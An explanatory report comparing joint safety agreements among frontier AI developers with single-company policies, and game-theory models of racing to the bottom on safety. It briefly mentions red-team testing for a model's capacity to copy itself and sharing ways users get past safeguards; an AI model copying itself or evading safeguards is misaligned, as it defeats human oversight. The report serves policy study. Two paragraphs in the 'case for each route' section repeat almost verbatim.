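# Industry-wide versus company-by-company safety agreements among frontier AI developers

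## What is the difference between a joint agreement and a company's own safety policy?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These models are general-purpose, so the same system can write software, answer questions about virology and carry out long tasks on a computer. Knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher can also help someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Governments have so far left much of the work of managing such risks to developers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that most of these efforts were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write some practices into law. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and treats companies' voluntary commitments as what governs the most capable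 systems in practice.

A reasonable short list of frontier AI developers in late 2026 is Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Their executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the 2026 Accord) on 29 September, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Nvidia differs from the others because its main business is selling the chips on which others train their models, though it also builds models and has a risk policy for them. A longer list would add Microsoft and Amazon, and companies outside the United States such as Mistral AI in France and Zhipu.ai in China. The list changes over time because the definition of "frontier AI" that sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in 2024, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), depends on what the most advanced models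 can do. A developer whose models stop improving therefore drops off the list.

A joint commitment is a safety promise that several developers make in the same text or through a shared body. The 2026 Accord is an example. A company policy is a safety framework that one developer writes, applies and can revise alone. The longest-running example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dates from September 2023 and reached version 3.4 in July 2026.

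### Five points of comparison

The table compares that policy with the 2026 Accord. Mascellino (2026) described the Accord's terms the day after the signing, in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

| | The 2026 Accord | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | The White House and six companies | Anthropic |
| Who can change it | The signatories together | Anthropic's board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy |
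| Who checks | An internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of the board, at each company | Company staff, with an outside review of procedures about once a year |
| What follows a breach | No announced penalty | An internal investigation, correction and a report to the board |
| Who stays outside | Every developer that did not sign | Every other developer |

The largest practical difference is who can change the text. Version 3.4 is the ninth edition of Anthropic's policy, and five of those editions came out between February and July 2026. Some changes tightened the policy. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from management, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Other changes loosened it. Until July, Anthropic promised to show its full, unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, and it now promises to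 show them to at least 200 employees. Anthropic publishes a log of every change, so outsiders can follow the changes but can't vote on them. A signatory to a joint agreement that wants a weaker promise has to persuade the others, withdraw publicly, or quietly stop complying. Needing the others' agreement also slows down a signatory that wants a stronger promise.

A joint agreement and a company's own policy are checked in more similar ways than one might expect. The layers of control that Mascellino describes all concern a company's dealings with its own staff, auditor and board. None of them lets a rival inspect the company, although President Trump said of the companies that "they're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Anthropic's policy also provides for an outside reviewer, under narrow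 conditions. The company must commission a full external review when a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would need. The Trust can also ask for one at other times. A more limited yearly review covers whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

Neither text sets much of a penalty for a breach. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that the White House announced no means of enforcing the Accord; "morally binding" was Trump's phrase. At Anthropic, employees can report suspected violations anonymously, the board hears about the reports every quarter, and the company may, but need not, disclose serious ones to the public. In both cases the main sanction is embarrassment. A joint agreement probably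 adds a little to that, because the other signatories have made the same commitments and can object when one of them ignores the text.

Microsoft and Amazon both signed in Seoul and have policies of their own, but neither signed the 2026 Accord, nor did any company based outside the United States. A company's policy is meant to bind only that company, but when a joint commitment leaves some developers out, they can profit from the restraint of those that signed.

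### Where the two kinds overlap

Many real arrangements combine the two. The clearest example is the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which sixteen companies signed one text promising that each would write its own policy. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to name the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and could change its approach later as long as it explained why in public. The joint text therefore commits each company to having a policy but leaves almost all of the policy's content to the company.

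METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The paper reports twelve published policies by December 2025 and four more companies that had joined the original sixteen.

Anthropic's policy blurs the distinction between a company policy and a joint agreement. Much of it consists of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. An appendix adds a few promises that depend on what competitors do.

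A shared body may set no rules. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and companies can belong to such a forum, share research and attend every meeting without promising one another any particular safeguard. The signatories of the 2026 Accord likewise agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. That promise commits them to hold meetings, so its value depends on what the meetings produce.

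Companies make some promises to a government rather than to their rivals. In May 2026, companies including Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let US officials evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Several developers accepted similar terms, but their agreements were with the Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation coordinates the reviews.

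### One safeguard under four arrangements

The form of a safety promise matters a lot. Suppose, for example, that a developer has trained a new model and wants to know before release whether it would help someone make a biological weapon.

A company that writes its own safety policy decides both what to look for and how much help is too much. Anthropic's threshold is a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For models at that level, it promises to maintain protections that include classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers), limits on who may bypass them, and payments to outsiders who find ways around them. OpenAI's threshold, as METR quoted it in December 2025, also concerned novices,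 but measured the model's help against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's depended on whether the model would add to the expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. All three thresholds are reasonable, but a given model could cross one and not another, and words like "significantly" and "meaningful" leave room for argument even inside one company.

The evidence is also hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026), explaining its February rewrite, reported that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing those tests does not establish that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished. It applied the safeguards anyway. Bengio and colleagues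 record that several other developers released models in 2025 with extra protections because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

A joint pledge makes the precaution a shared obligation, but also a vaguer one. The Seoul text obliges signatories to assess severe risks before deployment but never mentions biology. The 2026 Accord's first layer of controls does cover monitoring for biological and chemical dangers, along with cybersecurity, during both training and deployment. But as Mascellino describes them, the Accord's four layers concern whether a company has controls and whether they work, not how capable a model must be before the controls have to tighten.

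A shared technical standard could settle that by fixing the tasks, the comparison group and the score, so that two companies testing equally capable models would have to reach the same verdict. At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, with biological and chemical weapons among the examples, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two years later, the US government was reportedly still negotiating voluntary standards for the release of advanced models (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides part of such a standard. It requires signatories to have measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, but lets them define the tiers themselves.

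The fourth arrangement is law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. Each company still picks its own thresholds, but it now breaks the law if it doesn't follow its framework.

Of the four arrangements, only a technical standard, once finished, would prevent a company from choosing its own threshold, and it is the furthest from completion.

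### The case for each route

The argument for acting jointly is that a developer that holds back a model for further testing loses time, customers and perhaps staff to rivals that do not. If all of them accept the same delay, none falls behind. Anthropic gives this as its reason for no longer promising to hold its own models to a fixed level of risk whatever others do. It argues that if one company paused while the rest pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, since it explains why the company withdrew a promise, but that does not make the reasoning wrong. Anthropic also concedes in its policy that the situation "has not yet arisen".

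Anthropic also says that some safeguards are beyond any one company. It cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies. This seems to me to support government involvement more than a pact among rivals.

A developer that holds back a model for further testing loses time, customers and perhaps staff to rivals that do not. The argument for acting jointly is that if all developers accept the same delay, none falls behind. Anthropic gives this as its reason for no longer promising to hold its own models to a fixed level of risk whatever others do. It argues that if one company paused while the rest continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It concedes that this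 situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic has an interest in the argument, because it explains why the company withdrew a promise, but that interest does not affect whether the logic is sound.

Anthropic also argues that some safeguards are beyond any one company. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies. This supports government involvement more than it supports an agreement among rival companies.

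A company can adopt its own safety policy faster than a joint agreement because it doesn't have to negotiate with anyone. It also avoids the questions that planning with competitors can raise under antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between rivals that restrain competition. Anthropic's first policy came out eight months before the Seoul summit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and Anthropic credits its own example for this. The timing is consistent with that claim, but all three companies faced much the same public pressure, so the other two might have adopted frameworks anyway.

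Differences between company policies are also useful while nobody knows which tests and thresholds work best. For instance, Google DeepMind's policy covers harmful manipulation of people, which Anthropic's and Amazon's did not list among their main threats when METR compared the policies. But letting each company write its own policy also leaves gaps. METR found conditions for halting a model's development in only eight of the twelve policies.

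A company writing its own policy can set a stricter rule than its rivals would agree to. Anthropic did so in 2023, when it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, it replaced that commitment with a policy that separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

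## Why might a developer cut safety when its rivals do?

When Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to pause, it argued that a developer that stops alone lets less careful rivals set the pace. Economists and philosophers have modeled that argument for more than a decade, asking when companies that would all prefer a slower, safer race will run a fast one anyway. The result is commonly called a race to the bottom, in which each company lowers its safety effort because its rivals are lowering theirs or might.

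### Two companies, four outcomes

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose either to race or to show restraint, which means testing thoroughly and delaying a model that looks dangerous. Each cell in the table gives illustrative numbers for what A gets, then what B gets.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if both restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise from B to restrain doesn't solve the problem, because A does better by racing even if it believes the promise.

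The game changes if the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because a rushed model could cause a disaster that ruins the racer too. If B restrains, A now prefers to restrain as well, since that gives it 3 rather than 2. The same is true for B, so mutual restraint is stable. But mutual racing is stable too, because a company that restrains while its rival races still gets 0 instead of 1. This second game is a stag hunt, in which the obstacle to mutual restraint is a lack of trust. With these payoffs, A should restrain only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Two companies that both want restraint can therefore end up racing because each fears the other will race.

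A blog post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how dangerous AI has to be for the first game to turn into the second, in the extreme case where the choice is whether to build superintelligent AI at all. If W is the value of winning, D is the loss from a disaster, p is the chance of disaster, and the outcome where nobody builds is worth zero, then building alone is worth (1 − p) × W − p × D. This is negative once p exceeds W / (W + D). The threshold is 50 percent if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if it is nine times as bad. The game depends on the decision-maker's own view of p, W and D, so two executives who read the same evidence could be playing different games.

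Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three were at OpenAI, identify five factors that make cooperation between developers more likely. Each one corresponds to a part of the table:

- high trust, which is A's confidence that B will restrain
- a large shared gain from cooperating (the 3)
- low exposure if the other side doesn't cooperate (the 0)
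- a low advantage from racing alone (the 4)
- a large shared loss if everyone races (the 1)

Which game the developers are in therefore depends on the market, above all on how much a company gains by being first. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage, and describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. Later entrants can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for regulation to become clearer, and in some industries they do better than the pioneer. AI development may also have no end point, in which case companies keep competing to stay ahead.

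### More rivals and more information

With more than two companies, how much they cut safety depends on how many there are and what they know about one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early model of this, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

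A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams slightly lowers its safety level, s, its chance of winning rises by the size of the reduction divided by μ, which measures how much skill matters relative to corner-cutting. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to the team, where e is the level of enmity between teams. But the team already had a 1-in-n chance of winning, and in that case the reduction makes a disaster more likely. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain per unit of reduction, s × e / μ, equals the expected loss, 1 / n. The equilibrium safety level is therefore s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more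 enmity lower it, and a higher μ raises it.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information usually raises the risk here because a leader that can see the runner-up's capability keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is at its maximum, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether the race is close. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams reduces the risk, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's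 capability than only their own.

Two of the model's assumptions matter for companies. First, the teams choose only once, so none can respond to a rival that cuts safety. Second, a disaster leaves every team with zero, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, so the team that caused it is no worse off than the others.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors make the race riskier, but for a different reason. In its model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work, and each must divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed.

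Companies can also expect to gain from achieving AGI when there are fewer of them than a critical number, but above that number they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A company that dropped out would lose its chance of winning and gain little protection, since it would still suffer a catastrophe caused by a rival. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, that companies keep racing "because other firms are racing." The effect of extra resources depends on the same critical number. They always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few companies they can also lower the risk, because each company can use them to increase both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated market.

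### How much slower would a common rule be?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify how racing differs from acting together. In the model, three developers go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research, chooses a fixed share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

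One reason to pick a high share is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A developer that speeds up raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three companies' value, but it considers only its own loss, a third of the total. The other reason is competition for commercial leadership. If all three arrive together, each has a one-in-three chance of winning it. A developer that arrives a year before two rivals who are tied with each other has a 55 percent chance. That gain comes entirely at the rivals' expense, and nobody's odds would change if all three arrived a year earlier.

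Gan combines these forces into a hurdle, the smallest reduction in cumulative hazard for which a developer will accept one more month of delay. For a group that decides together, the hurdle is 0.25 percent a month, the rate at which it discounts future profit. For a racing developer, it is 8.3 percent, 33 times as high. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5.

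Cutting research delays arrival by less than one might expect. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the developer does, so a slower developer reaches each later stage with more of it. Research speed also rises only with the square root of the computing power used. If x is the research share in percent and T is the length of the takeoff period in months, then:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

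At a research share of 50 percent, T is 18 months. At 25 percent, the square root is 1.41, the right-hand side comes to about 3.59, and T is 22.1 months. Halving the research share therefore adds only about four months. A long delay requires cutting research almost to nothing, as the main results show:

| Arrangement | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
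| Three developers, no contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that delays arrival by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The first row contains inputs. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe under strict safety regulation. Gan assumed the 50 percent research share, the 5 percent safety share, the growth of computing power, the discount rate and a prize worth half of the industry's final value, and set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would choose 50 percent. The model therefore estimates how much a common rule would change if developers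 raced at this speed, but it isn't evidence that they do.

The 69-month delay should still be interpreted with caution. A research share of 0.06 percent would nearly halt capability research for almost six years, and Gan's common rule maximises the companies' joint value without counting what customers lose by waiting. It is easier to imagine anyone accepting a delay of at most a year, but that would leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

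The contest seems to be the main cause of the extra risk from racing, but its share depends on whether Gan removes it before or after the externality. Removing the contest first eliminates 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The shares differ because each force magnifies the other. When racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, they fall to 69 and 20 percent.

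Gan also tests a rule requiring every developer to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety. Alone, this rule lowers the chance of catastrophe under racing only from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. Combined with a common rule on research, it lowers the chance to 4.1 percent. Racing developers offset part of the extra safety by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, which is why Gan expects little slowing from the 2026 Accord, whose controls don't limit speed. However, this leaves no computing power for serving customers, which is possible only because Gan omits customer revenue from the developers' payoffs. Real companies need that revenue, so the model probably exaggerates this reaction.

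The model can't produce a 50 percent research share, however strong or weak the contest, if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, or if a year's pause would still leave that chance above about 49 percent. Developers may still race in these cases. With a 9- or 12-month takeoff and the contest at its original strength, they put everything except the safety share into research, and removing the contest first still closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk. The chance of catastrophe at full speed affects this result more than the length of the takeoff does. As that chance falls towards 11.8 percent, the part of the gap that closes when the contest is removed first shrinks to zero.

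The 11.8 percent limit is awkward because it is higher than the median AI researcher's estimate, which is 5 to 10 percent in surveys Gan cites. Gan replies that the model uses the risk of a takeoff at full speed, which should be higher than estimates of overall risk. That is reasonable, but the results still depend on a fairly pessimistic view of the danger. They also depend on safety research making progress during a delay. If it made none, waiting would only prolong developers' exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule wouldn't slow them down.

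### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan then has one of the three developers cut its research alone, while the other two choose their best response. The last column compares the resulting fall in risk with the fall if the same limit bound all three.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had the same limit | Share of the common rule's benefit |
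|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

A developer that almost gives up capability research thus lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57 percent, mostly by removing its own contribution to the danger. Gan's formulas imply a chance of about 61 percent if the rivals hadn't reacted, so their slowing down accounts for only about four points of the drop. Small acts of restraint could even make rivals speed up. With three developers, that happens when the prize is worth less than three times what each company keeps regardless of who wins. Gan's baseline sets it at exactly three times, so the direction of the rivals' response depends on an assumed number.

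Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, a company that can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Rivals in Gan's model also slow down when the restraint is large, so the two models differ mainly in how much the slowdown achieves. The more hopeful result depends heavily on competitors believing the commitment, and a policy that a company can revise alone may not convince them.

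Gan's developers also can't adjust their research shares as they watch each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change their development speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a shared risk of disaster appears once the more capable company's technology gets ahead of that knowledge. Each company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether "pacing", which means keeping capability level with safety knowledge, can last without an outside enforcer.

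Whether a developer cuts safety when its rivals do depends on how dangerous racing is relative to what a company earns by it. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger in a single rate, the effective hazard, and derive two cutoffs for it. Suppose a company's own progress raises its profit at rate 2, its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate 1, and safety advances at half of a company's top speed. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, permanent pacing is not stable, because each company would do better by racing whatever the other did. Between the cutoffs, pacing and racing are both stable, as in the stag hunt. Above 1, racing by both companies is no longer an equilibrium. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), similarly finds that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, companies want to stop if and only if their rivals stop.

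In the middle range, slowing down alone can still reduce a company's profit. With an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if the rival then keeps racing, compared with 0.3448 if the leader had raced from the start. The loss is only about 1.5 percent, but a profit-maximising company would refuse to slow down. The same slowdown succeeds if the rival responds by pacing.

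Restraint is also easier to start early. When capabilities are far ahead of safety, the leader in this model keeps racing even if its rival is willing to cooperate, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about whether seeing rivals' progress helps safety. They find that pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide new models until deployment, since a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. In Armstrong and colleagues' older model, each team moves only once, so knowing that a rival is close only gives it a reason to cut safety. Frontier developers have been releasing models in response to one another for years, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that companies can react to each other seems closer to their situation, although it leaves open how well they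 can detect cheating.

### When safety pays

In a talk, *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, Askell asks why competition doesn't wear down safety more often in other markets, and answers that customers, liability law and regulation normally reward safe products. According to the 2019 paper, customers who can judge safety pay less for dangerous products or avoid them, and a company that sells such products loses its reputation and may face lawsuits or burdensome new rules.

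These incentives can be more powerful than a shared fear of disaster. If racing in the first payoff table also cost a company 2 in expected lawsuits and lost customers, whatever its rival did, racing alone would be worth 2 instead of 4, and racing against a racing rival would be worth −1 instead of 1. Restraint would then be the better choice in both cases, so the company would no longer need to trust its rival. With these payoffs, any private cost of racing above 1 would have the same effect.

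Whether frontier developers face a cost that large probably depends on the kind of harm. A business that buys a coding assistant will notice if the assistant deletes files, and can switch to a competitor. The business gains very little from a safeguard that stops a stranger from getting help with a pathogen. Askell and colleagues expect customers to know little about the safety of complex AI systems, and companies to underinvest in preventing harm to people who aren't their customers.

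In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) makes a similar distinction. Market forces reinforce liability for product accidents and small risks, but both are weaker for catastrophes. A company can't pay damages greater than its assets, and it may expect the government to rescue it. Trout argues for compulsory insurance and works for a company that insures AI risks, but this interest doesn't affect the limit on what a bankrupt company can pay.

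Companies also have motives other than profit, and their staff and executives often care what their products do. Askell and colleagues assume that developers seek only profit in order to analyse a kind of worst case, but they don't find the assumption plausible. They also warn that treating companies as though they care only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

### What the models can show about real companies

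These models show that companies can race to the bottom without being reckless or dishonest. They also identify four quantities to measure: the advantage of being first, the number of close rivals, the harm an accident would do to the company responsible, and how quickly rivals can detect and respond to a change of pace. But none of the models estimates these quantities from company records, and some of their conclusions reverse when an assumption changes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accordingly argues that competition doesn't always reduce safety, and that researchers need to establish its effects in each setting.

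Expert opinion can't establish how often developers have dropped safeguards because of a rival. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5, and the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from them within five years at 16.6 percent. But these ratings measure how worried the experts were, and the category included races between states as well as companies.

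The models also treat each company as a single decision-maker that weighs gains against losses. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how safety can erode without any such calculation. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, engineers had documented damage to its seals on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, and under pressure to keep to the launch schedule, people who urged caution had to prove that a flight was unsafe. A developer's safety standards could slip in the same way while its staff sincerely believed they were keeping every promise. Changing the incentives might ease the commercial pressure, but it wouldn't by itself correct that belief.

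A race to the bottom is hard to identify from the outside. A developer that relaxes a safeguard soon after a rival's release may be responding to the rival, or it may have learned that the safeguard did little, or gradually stopped taking the danger seriously. Outsiders can't tell which from the timing alone. They would need evidence of the company's reasons, such as internal records or a policy that names competitors as grounds for the change.

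## What have the companies promised together?

In the models of racing, a joint agreement helps mainly by slowing every developer down. Frontier developers have never signed such an agreement. Between 2023 and 2026 they promised to test new AI models, report on them, write safety policies and hire auditors. Their one promise to stop work on a model, made in Seoul in May 2024, applies only if they cannot make it safe enough by their own standards.

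### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, seven companies accepted eight voluntary commitments at the Biden White House. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy of the administration's fact sheet, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full wording is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies agreed to:

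- carry out red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company deliberately try to make a model do harm
- work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images
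- publish reports on what new models can and cannot do
- give priority to research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

The promises on red-teaming are the most detailed. The companies promised to give significant attention to hacking, control of physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and its capacity to help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons. They also promised to draw on independent experts when designing these tests.

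The text has no rule for what a company must do when tests go badly. A company could find that its model was good at hacking, report this without the dangerous details, and release the model without breaking any of the eight commitments. The preamble mentions a duty to make sure products are safe before releasing them to the public, but none of the commitments makes this a condition for release.

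The promises also covered fewer models than the fact sheet suggested. It said the companies would test "their AI systems before their release". In the full text, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. Ee and O'Brien call this explicit focus on frontier models notable in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. But it is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the date of each release. If it means July 2023, the commitments cover every leading model since then. If it means the date of each release, they cover only a model more powerful than everything already on the market, and a company releasing the second most powerful model could skip the tests.

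In September 2023, eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applies to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced existing model. This change was sensible because most of the newcomers weren't competing to build the world's most capable general-purpose model, so the July wording might have left them with nothing to test. The new version also requires red-teaming to be consistent with privacy law, regulations and contracts, which the July text does not.

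The administration presented both sets of promises as temporary. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls them "an important bridge to government action", and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

### The Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023, the seven companies agreed to "establish or join a forum" for developing and adopting shared safety standards, as part of their promise on information sharing. Within a week, four of them founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, so every company from the July signing except Inflection had become a member.

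The Forum publishes technical reports on topics such as testing for dangerous capabilities, setting risk thresholds and using outside assessors. These reports give companies a common vocabulary, even where their policies differ. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm.

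An arrangement like this can work without much trust between rivals. If one member finds a trick that gets past its safeguards, it can warn the others, whose models may well have the same weakness. The sender gives up little by sharing the warning and doesn't have to slow down.

It doesn't oblige the recipient to do anything either. The Forum cannot order a member to fix a flaw, delay a release or accept an inspection. The July 2023 text described a forum that could "facilitate" information sharing and technical working groups, with no power to enforce the standards it developed.

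### Seoul and the promise to stop

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024 came from a much wider range of countries. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty. These four signed only days before the summit in France at which the original signatories' safety frameworks were due.

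The signatories reaffirmed commitments on all eight subjects from the White House list, and then agreed to a procedure for severe risks:

1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds.
4. Continue developing and deploying the model only if the remaining risk stays below them.
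5. If no safeguards can achieve that, do not develop or deploy the model at all.

This fills the main gap in the 2023 text, because a bad test result now has a consequence. The Seoul text also includes the word "develop", so a company that follows it has to stop training a dangerous model and using it internally, which a promise only not to release the model would still allow.

However, the company that picks the threshold also decides whether a model has crossed it and whether the safeguards are good enough. A company that badly wants to continue could relax any of these judgments. The text provides some protection, since companies must explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations, and it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold. A vague threshold would therefore fit the text poorly, but nobody is responsible for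 rejecting one.

The provisions on openness are weaker. Companies promised to be transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society. They should share some of the withheld details with trusted bodies such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". They must also explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models and their compliance. A company could meet the literal terms of that requirement by saying that no outsiders take part.

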